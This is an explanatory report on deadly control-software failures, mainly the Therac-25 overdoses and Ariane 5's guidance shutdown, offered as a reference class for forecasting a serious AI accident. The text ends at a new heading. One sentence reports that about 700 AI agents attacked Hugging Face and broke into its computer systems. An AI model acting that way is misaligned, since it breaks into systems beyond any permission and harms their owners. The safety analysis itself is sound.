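# Deadly and Destructive Control-Software Failures as a Guide to the First Serious AI Accident

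## What is a control-software failure, and what is a reference class?

Control software is software whose output moves, powers or shuts down physical equipment, or tells operators the state of that equipment. It steers airliners, opens valves in chemical plants and drives the alarm screens in the control rooms of power grids. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) has a wider term, operational technology, which takes in any programmable system that monitors or controls physical devices and processes. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

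Faults in such software have killed people and wrecked equipment, and four cases have become the standard examples. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout that spread after the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings.

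People wrote all of that code, line by line. If AI systems come to control equipment of this kind, or to write the code that does, the old accidents might indicate how many people the first serious AI accident would harm and how long it would take to find the cause. They might also mislead, either because AI differs from older software in ways that matter or because four famous accidents are a poor sample of the rest.

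### The control loop

A central heating system contains a simple control loop. A thermometer measures the temperature in the hall, and a small program in the thermostat compares the reading with the temperature someone has set, say 20 degrees. If the reading is lower, the program sends a signal that opens the boiler's gas valve. The house warms up, the reading rises, and the program closes the valve. The thermometer is the sensor, and the valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the world at the software's command. The operator is the person who set the temperature and who will eventually notice if the house is cold.

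Industrial plants have the same arrangement on a larger scale. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* lists sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves, breakers and motors, and the signals that pass between them. The entry does not mention the operator, but one can seldom explain an accident without considering the operator's role.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026), a safety engineer at MIT, points out that a controller acts on a stored picture of the equipment, which she calls the process model. This is a mental picture in a human operator and a set of variables in software. The thermostat's process model is a single number. If afternoon sun falls on the thermometer, that number may be 24 while the bedrooms are at 15, and the program will keep the boiler off, as its code prescribes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on Leveson's work, trace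 many accidents to an incorrect process model. They also sort unsafe control actions into four kinds: a command that safety requires is not given, an unsafe command is given, a safe command is given too early or too late, or an action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Software produces erroneous output when it keeps running but gives wrong commands or data. In a silent failure, it stops giving output without any warning. People notice a silent failure of their home's heating within hours because they get cold. But a grid operator whose screen shows no alarms can't tell from the screen whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has stopped.

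As software has taken over more of the control loop, operators, according to Leveson, spend less time working the equipment and more time supervising automated controllers, and they make mistakes because they are confused about what state the system is in. She expects AI in process control to make this worse. This is an expert's forecast, but the same kind of confusion played a part in several of the old accidents.

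### Faults, failures and accidents

A fault is a defect in the design or code, a failure is wrong behaviour in use, and an accident is a failure that ends in harm. These definitions come, with small changes, from a standard vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out that vocabulary and includes a step between fault and failure called an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not affect its outward behaviour. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and many errors never cause a failure, so a program can carry a lethal fault for years without failing.

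In August 2005, a software fault caused a failure on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur, but nobody was hurt. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that one of the aircraft's accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, had broken. The unit that handled its data had recorded the breakdown, but because of a software flaw it did not recheck the accelerometer after someone switched the power off and on. The pilot then saw contradictory warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. He disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. He eventually returned to Perth and landed safely.

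Leveson objects to the word "failure" for software because a program does not wear out as a valve does. In her account, software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a machine where that behaviour is unsafe. She traces most software-related losses to requirements that assumed something false about the equipment or left out a situation that later arose. Her view is closer than it sounds to that of Avižienis and colleagues, who also count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification. Her objection remains useful as a warning that a program can pass every test against its specification and still kill someone. "Fault" therefore has to cover bad design as well as bad code.

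A race condition is a fault whose effect depends on the order or timing in which parts of a program run. Suppose one part of the thermostat's program stores a new setting digit by digit, while another part reads the setting every few seconds. If someone changes 19 to 20 and the reading happens after the first digit has changed but before the second has, the program reads 29 and heats the house accordingly. Testers easily miss such faults, because they could change the setting a thousand times without a reading happening at that instant.

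How much harm the wrong setting of 29 does depends on the machinery around the program. Authority is how far and how often software can move an actuator before something else limits it. An interlock is a device, usually hardware, that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. For example, a boiler has a heat-sensitive switch that cuts off the gas when the water gets too hot. With the switch, a wrong setting means a stuffy night and a larger bill. Without it, the boiler's safety depends on the program alone.

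Redundancy, the other usual protection, provides a second sensor or computer in case the first one breaks. It works well when parts wear out at different times, but badly against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables a system and its backup together. Two thermometers in the same patch of sun will give the same wrong reading, and two computers that run the same program on the same input will make the same mistake.

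Air traffic controllers near Los Angeles lost a main system and its backup in September 2004. A countdown timer in their centre's software reached zero and shut the main system down, which cut off voice contact with the aircraft. The backup came on and failed within a minute. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the timer fault and was already distributing a patch. It had ordered a restart every 30 days in the meantime, but nobody had carried out the order. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times, and the National Research Council credits the collision-warning devices on board, which did not depend on the centre, with preventing a crash. The Council gives no cause for the backup's failure, so it is unclear whether this was a common-cause failure in the strict sense. The case does fit the Council's general remark that accidents usually have several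 causes and that software is rarely the only one, since the missed restart mattered as much as the timer.

### Predicting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that a forecaster can use their frequencies and outcomes to predict it. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and style of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how novels usually sell. People rely on singular information, even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information.

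In the 1970s Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight. Kahneman and Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting the inside view, which works from the details of one's own case, and the outside view, which starts from the outcomes of similar cases, the reference class. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy here a fluke, and claims only that with a well-chosen class it shows roughly where the answer lies.

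The 1977 report turns the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class, works out its average and spread, makes an estimate of the particular case, judges how predictable such cases are, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and actual outcomes, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor thinks he could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

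Nobody has a track record of predicting AI accidents, so ρ should be low, which keeps the forecast close to the class average. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of class. Kahneman and Tversky describe this choice as a trade-off. A broad class gives better statistics but may be too mixed to resemble the new case, while a narrow one resembles it more closely but may have too few cases to show the range of possible outcomes. They also acknowledge that some problems are nearly unique, with little or no distributional information. When a suitable class is hard to find, they suggest predicting a different quantity. For example, percentage cost overruns are easier to compare across technologies than development costs. Similarly, one might ask how many people a single fault harms in software that controls equipment, rather than what AI in general will do.

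The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg brought the method into government. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduces it to three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British road building he used 172 completed projects. Four fifths of them went over budget by 32 percent or less, so a planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun should add 32 percent to the estimate. The first practical use came in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected to pay about £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Without needing to know what would go wrong with the tram, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the figures for past rail projects and calculated that an 80 percent chance of staying within budget required £400 million.

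Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky also concede the first point, but argue that trying to predict rare exceptions is usually not worth the many false alarms it raises. That argument is persuasive for book sales, but one missed disaster may do more harm than a long run of false alarms.

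### What counts as the first serious accident

A forecast of the first serious accident needs a threshold for "serious", and the best-known official attempt at one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, published its draft definitions in May of that year. A serious AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of these:

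- the death of a person, or serious harm to the health of a person or group;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure";
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that also "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda add that seriousness is "highly context-dependent" and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Other bodies define these terms differently, and according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus as of July 2025 even on what an AI incident is.

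The wording is easier to understand when applied to the four old accidents as if AI had been involved. The first Therac-25 overdose, in 1985, would already qualify as a serious incident because it badly injured a patient, who survived. Ariane 5 hurt nobody and would qualify only because of the value of what it destroyed. The 2003 blackout has the best claim to be a disaster, but it fits the infrastructure clause badly because the power came back, so it would have to qualify through deaths or damage. The two 737 MAX crashes killed far more people than the Therac-25, but it is debatable whether they tested a society's capacity to cope.

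The date of the "first serious accident" depends on the threshold. If one death is enough, it has already happened. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. If "serious" means hundreds of deaths from one fault, the comparable case is the 737 MAX. The OECD's terms also cover much more than machinery. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They broke into computer systems but moved no physical equipment, and Globaia's *Already Happening*, a web catalogue of AI harms, classes the attack as an incident.

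This report concerns a narrower event, the AI-linked engineering disaster. This is an accident with deaths or major physical damage in which an AI system, or code that an AI system wrote, gave or shaped the harmful command or information. The definition includes code because a pump controller that contains no AI might still run a faulty routine that a coding assistant wrote two years earlier. The words "use" and "indirectly" in the OECD's definition seem broad enough to cover that case, provided that someone finds out where the routine came from.

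The four accidents are candidates for the reference class of the first serious AI accident, but they are a biased sample. They are famous because they were deadly, expensive or embarrassing, and because investigators published long accounts of them. They are therefore good evidence of how a fault turns into harm, but poor evidence of how often it does, since they leave out smaller accidents and control programs that never hurt anyone. We would need to compare them with wider counts of software-related accidents to know whether even their size is typical.

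## How did the Therac-25 overdose its patients?

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made it and released the commercial version in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Some of the six overdoses were roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose.

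No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and government files. AECL kept its software design confidential, so the paper's explanation of the code relies on what the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that the company's description leaves some questions unanswered.

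### The beam and the turntable

Electrons do not travel far into the body, so doctors use them against shallow tumours and X-rays against deeper ones. The Therac-25 could deliver either. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target, and the X-rays then passed through a flattener, a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that the machine needed about 100 times the electron current used in electron treatment. That current was safe for the patient only while the target and the flattener were in its path.

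A turntable moved the right parts into the beam. In the electron position, it held magnets that spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. In the X-ray position, it held the target and the flattener. Both positions also had an ion chamber to measure the dose. In the field-light position, the turntable held a mirror, and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall. This position had no ion chamber because nobody expected the beam to come on there. Three small switches signalled the turntable's position to the computer.

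AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to machines that hospitals already used without one, and both kept the standard hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code, and apparently left very little documentation. The same program set the beam, moved the turntable and checked the turntable's position, so one fault could create a dangerous setting and also keep the machine from detecting it.

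### Six patients

Radiation doses were then measured in rads, and a single treatment is usually about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, but the Therac-25 overdoses fell on small areas, so the harm depended on which tissue the beam hit. The table gives the usual single dose where Leveson and Turner do not report the prescribed dose.

| Date and place | Intended dose (rads) | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
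|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | About 200 (usual dose) | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | About 200 (usual dose) | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November 1985 |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | About 200 (usual dose) | No figure, but much less than at Yakima in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; minor disability after surgery |
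| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 200 (usual dose) | Over 4,000; up to 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April 1987; already had terminal cancer |

The dose estimates are rough. When clinics later simulated the faults, the dose varied enormously between machines because the software started their beams at very different pulse rates.

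The best-supported death toll is three, though counts differ because most of the patients were already seriously ill. Nobody disputes the two deaths at Tyler. The third is the 1987 Yakima death, which Leveson and Turner attribute to complications of the overdose, although the man's cancer was terminal and his family claimed only that the overdose had shortened his life. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) gives four, a total that must include the Hamilton patient. Her autopsy gave cancer as the cause of death, but noted that she would have needed a new hip because of the radiation.

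### The missed correction at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, a dose of electrons to the upper back. The operator, who had become a fast typist, entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, so she turned it on.

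The mistake was harmless in itself, and she had corrected it. The harm came from a race condition between parts of the program that ran side by side and shared the same memory. When an operator chose a mode and an energy, the program stored them as a two-byte number. One part of the program used one byte to position the turntable, and another part, the data-entry routine, used the other byte to choose the beam settings. Leveson and Turner's account allows a reconstruction of what happened next:

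1. The operator typed "x" and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine looked up the settings for an X-ray beam and started to adjust the magnets that steer the beam, which took about 8 seconds.
3. During this wait, the program was supposed to keep checking for edits. It did so only while a certain marker in memory was on, and because of a coding error it turned the marker off after the first short delay, before the remaining magnets were ready.
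4. Within the 8 seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen showed the correction, and the turntable moved to the electron position.
5. The magnets finished moving. The program still had its record that data entry was complete, so it went on to the next phase without looking up the beam settings again.

The machine now had the beam settings for X-rays and the turntable position for electrons, with no target or flattener in the beam's path. The program apparently did not check that the two matched. The beam delivered the overdose in less than a second, to an area about a centimetre across.

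The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, the less serious of the machine's two kinds of stop. It showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the beam was so intense that it had saturated the ion chamber measuring the dose. The operator thought the patient had received too little, so she pressed the "P" key to proceed. He had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up to fetch help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

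Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, repeated her keystrokes until they found that the speed of the correction mattered. Hager needed some practice to type quickly enough to trigger the malfunction at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

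Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that testing is unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very short interval. The record at the Tyler clinic supports him, since it had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, Leveson (1995) estimates that the software worked correctly tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. She argues that AECL took this reliability as proof of safety. But a program that rarely fails can still do serious harm when it does.

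### The counter at Yakima

The January 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. After taking two small test exposures on film, of 4 and 3 rads, the operator went into the treatment room to check the patient's position. He turned the turntable to the field-light position to see where the beam would fall. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position for a treatment of 79 rads.

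While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a set-up routine, often several hundred times. Each run added one to a number in memory. Another part of the program checked the turntable and blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place, but it skipped this check when the number was zero.

The number was stored in one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the program did not check the turntable, and the beam could come on with the mirror still in its path. This happened at Yakima, where the full 25-million-volt electron beam struck the mirror and scattered onto the patient's chest.

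The console showed no dose because the field-light position had no ion chamber. After five or six seconds the machine paused. The operator pressed "P", and the patient received a second dose. AECL's later measurements suggested that each dose was 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The company's engineers spent a week checking the hardware and concluded that a hardware fault was probably not the only cause. They then found the error in a counter in the code. They changed the program to store a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one.

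Nobody knows which faults caused the other three overdoses. Miller thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the 1987 Yakima accident. A few months before the Marietta overdose, AECL found a problem with the "cursor up" key at the clinic there and believed it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not establish whether that problem was related to the accidents.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

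Comparing the Therac-25 with the Therac-20 is close to a natural experiment, one that nobody planned. AECL had copied some Therac-20 routines into the Therac-25, and both machines' software descended from the Therac-6 code. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, tried to find out whether his Therac-20 had the same fault.

Borger's machine had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started to use it, and then not at all for months. He noticed that the students made many kinds of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. After two months, he traced the failures to the same software fault that had killed the patients in Tyler.

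On the Therac-20, the Tyler fault was only a nuisance, because separate circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on when the settings were wrong, whatever the software commanded. This comparison covers only one fault, and the machines differed in other ways, but it is still strong evidence that interlocks matter because it is clear how they prevented the harm. The interlocks also hid the fault. Since the Therac-20 never injured anyone, people put up with blown fuses that could have revealed a dangerous error in the code that AECL had reused.

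### Why AECL thought an overdose was impossible

In March 1983 AECL produced a fault tree for the Therac-25, an analysis that works back from a harmful event to its possible causes and gives each one a probability. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the larger number were the chance per treatment, the computer would select the wrong mode only once in 250 million treatments. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL justified neither number in its report.

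The numbers were so small because the analysis left out the kind of fault that later killed people. AECL assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. In the analysis, the computer could fail only through broken components or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise. The Tyler fault was a programming error that Hager could trigger whenever he typed fast enough.

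The error messages made overdoses harder for operators to recognise. Many were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the codes. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose had been either too high or too low. At one clinic the machine reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. Operators could restart the machine with a single key up to five times before they had to reset it. One operator testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

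AECL's response to the Hamilton accident added to this confidence. The machine there had stopped five times, each time showing that the patient had received no dose, and the operator had pressed "P" after each of the first four stops. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but suspected that one of the three turntable switches had briefly failed. When they simulated such a failure, they found that it could give the computer an ambiguous position. They changed the design to tolerate one bad switch, and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet the company admitted to the FDA that it could "only suspect" the cause. The weakness in the switches was real, so the repair was reasonable, but AECL had little reason to think that it had fixed what injured the patient.

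The first Yakima patient developed a striped burn in December 1985, three months after her clinic's machine had received the new switch design. The hospital asked AECL whether the machine could have caused the burn, and the company replied that neither a machine malfunction nor an operator error could have done so. It also wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it knew about the Hamilton accident and a lawsuit over the Marietta accident had been under way since November. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety had kept his staff from suspecting an overdose. They looked for other causes and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

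AECL gave the Tyler clinic a similar answer in March 1986. Its engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and, according to Hager, said they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested that an electric shock might have been the cause. An independent engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, it overdosed the second Tyler patient.

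Each accident was hard to interpret on its own. Radiation burns can take weeks to develop, cancer patients often have other symptoms, and the law at the time did not require hospitals to report accidents to the manufacturer or the FDA. But AECL was in a better position than any hospital to see the pattern. Shortly after the Marietta overdose, the physicist there asked the company whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it out, and its engineers told him it could not.

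### What the regulators required

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. Its letter of 15 April 1986 instructed them to remove the key's cap and tape over the switch contacts, without explaining why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the agency declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a plan for correcting it.

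The FDA and AECL then exchanged drafts for months while hospitals kept using the machine. The FDA repeatedly asked for a software test plan. AECL first answered that no single plan existed, because it had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years." Some of the planned changes would have prevented the second Yakima accident, according to an AECL manager, but nobody had installed them by then.

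After that accident, an FDA director wrote in an internal memo that his staff could not find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced the known faults were the last. On 10 February 1987, about 20 months after the Marietta overdose, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. It also required a hardware interlock that would confirm the turntable's position before the beam came on. Canada took similar action. In September 1985, an independent consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and the Canadian regulator had asked for one that November, but AECL had not installed it.

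The recommendation to stop treatment lasted until August 1987. By then AECL had agreed to more than 20 software changes, clearer error messages and several protections that did not depend on software. The most important was a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic harm.

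Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers had learned too little from them. They still replaced hardware interlocks with software and assumed that code safe in one machine would be safe in another. Radiotherapy machines had continued to overdose patients. Leveson praised the FDA's response once it understood the accidents, but called its later follow-through weak.

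She also wrote that, in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability estimate to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. But she looked only at accidents, so her observation cannot show how often such estimates are right. Her stronger argument is that probabilities cannot capture a specific design fault, because anyone who knew enough about the fault to calculate its probability could fix it instead.

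Leveson claims that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She gives no count, but if she is right, the Therac-25 is unusual, because both of its known faults were coding errors. AECL's decision to rely on software for protection was a more common mistake, and she believes engineers still make it.

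## Why did both of Ariane 5's guidance computers fail at once?

Ariane 5's first flight fits Leveson's claim about flawed requirements better than the Therac-25 does, because the program that ended the flight did what its specification required. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, developed the rocket to succeed Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996 it took off from Kourou, French Guiana, carrying four scientific satellites, and exploded less than a minute later.

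The two agencies appointed an independent Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the explosion to a single number that was too large for the space a programmer had given it.

### The guidance units

Ariane 5 relied on two inertial reference units to steer. Each contained accelerometers, gyroscopes to measure rotation, and a computer that calculated the rocket's angle and speed from their readings. The units sent these results to the main computer, which swivelled the nozzles of the main engine and the two solid-fuel boosters. One unit was active while the other ran alongside it on standby. If the active unit reported a failure, the main computer would switch to the standby unit, provided that unit was working. The two units had identical hardware and ran identical software, almost all of it from Ariane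 4.

Before launch, each unit uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find which way is north. This process, called alignment, works only while the rocket stands still in a known position. It also produces the horizontal bias, a measure of how precise the alignment is. Garlington (1997), an engineer who wrote flight-control software for military aircraft, stresses in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the horizontal bias is a calculated error and not a speed. But the alignment function treated any movement as sensor error, so after liftoff the rocket's horizontal speed increased the bias.

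### From ignition to explosion

The Board counted time from the command to ignite the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off.

| Seconds after the ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The guidance units enter flight mode, with the alignment function set to run for another 50 seconds |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit shuts down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The active unit shuts down |
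| About 37 | The booster nozzles, and slightly later the main engine's nozzle, swing as far as they can go |
| About 39 | The rocket starts to break up, and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 | The alignment function would have stopped |

Both units shut down when their programs tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The floating-point format stores a number's digits and scale separately, so it can hold much larger values than the integer format.

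In a signed four-bit number, the first bit indicates the sign and the other three stand for 4, 2 and 1. The largest number it can hold is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, written 0111. Adding one gives 1000, which the computer reads as −8 because the first bit now marks the number as negative. In a signed 16-bit number, the 15 bits after the sign stand for 16,384, 8,192 and so on down to 1. They add up to 32,767, so the number 32,768 doesn't fit.

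Engineers usually scale a measurement so that its largest expected value lands near that limit. In Garlington's invented example, the horizontal bias can reach 25 units. The program scales 25 to 32,767, so a value of 20, which he imagines as Ariane 4's maximum, becomes 26,214. A value of 26 would become about 34,078, which does not fit. The largest measurement the code can handle therefore depends on an estimate of how the rocket will fly.

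When the horizontal bias exceeded the limit, the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction, instead of storing a wrong number. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure to the main computer, saving a record of it in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed less than one 72-millisecond data cycle later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

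The active unit then reported its own failure by sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The data appeared to show a sharp turn that had not happened, so the main computer commanded a large correction. The rocket swung until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the force tore the boosters away from the main stage. In control-software terms, a shutdown became erroneous output. The mission would probably have failed even without the misread data, since the Board considered it lost as soon as both units had stopped.

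### A safety rule for the wrong kind of failure

A guidance computer that shut down in flight could not restart, because it could not recalculate the rocket's orientation. The Board therefore called the decision to shut down the processor the step that "finally proved fatal". It attributed this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which a quick switch to the backup is the right response. But this was a common-cause failure, so the rule shut down both computers even though neither had a physical fault.

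The Board suggested that the units could have continued to send their best estimate of the rocket's angle. It also objected to the view that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", and recommended assuming the opposite. ESA adopted the first idea. Its *Ariane 501* (1996) lists, among the corrections, a change that would stop a unit's processor from shutting down when it detected a fault.

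### Code that had no use after lift-off

The alignment function served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, but it kept running because of a requirement set more than ten years earlier for previous Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the guidance units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition. If someone stopped the countdown in the next few seconds, a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might miss a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the function run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control after a stop. The feature was useful once, in 1989.

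Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the project kept it so that the rocket would have the same software as Ariane 4. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

On Ariane 4 the function was harmless, because the rocket could not gain enough horizontal speed in the first 40 seconds of flight to push the horizontal bias near the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast and, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reached about 60 metres per second sideways 30 seconds after ignition. Ariane 4's flight path had contained the fault, much as the Therac-20's circuits had contained the Tyler fault. The Therac-20's engineers had installed those circuits as a protection, but Ariane 4's flight path protected the guidance software only by accident, so the engineers who moved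 the software to a faster rocket had no obvious reason to look for another protection.

The programmers had analysed every conversion that might cause this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected, because each check takes processor time and the target was to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity.

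*Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), a French article on software and management errors, reproduces some of the code. The program tests whether the vertical bias is above 32,767 and, if so, stores 32,767 instead. The line for the horizontal bias has no such test. Adding the same few instructions there would very likely have saved the rocket, because nothing needed an accurate alignment figure by then.

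The engineers left the three variables unprotected because they reasoned that each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check the reasoning. Several of the companies had agreed to the choice, but the source code contained no justification for it, so an outside reviewer would have had to find the assumption in a very large body of documents.

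### Tests without the real flight path

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit thoroughly for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 would need, but did not simulate the new rocket's countdown and flight. Engineers could have done so on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

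A second opportunity came when engineers ran many simulations of complete flights. These included the new flight path and much of the real equipment, but software models stood in for the two guidance units. The original plan had been to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 the project dropped that plan for several reasons:

- The units had supposedly passed all the tests they needed on their own.
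- The artificial signals would not be precise enough to test the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate equipment failures with a model but not with a real unit.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which made it hard to connect them.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better, because a system test should also show whether the parts work together. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the recorded flight path, and it failed as it had in flight.

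Cost may also have played a part. palm123 claims that CNES refused to pay for an 800,000-franc bench test of the complete electronics, but cites no document. FlightGlobal reports that the rocket carried Ariane 4 guidance units to save money. The Board's list of reasons from 1992 does not mention cost.

### Was it a software error?

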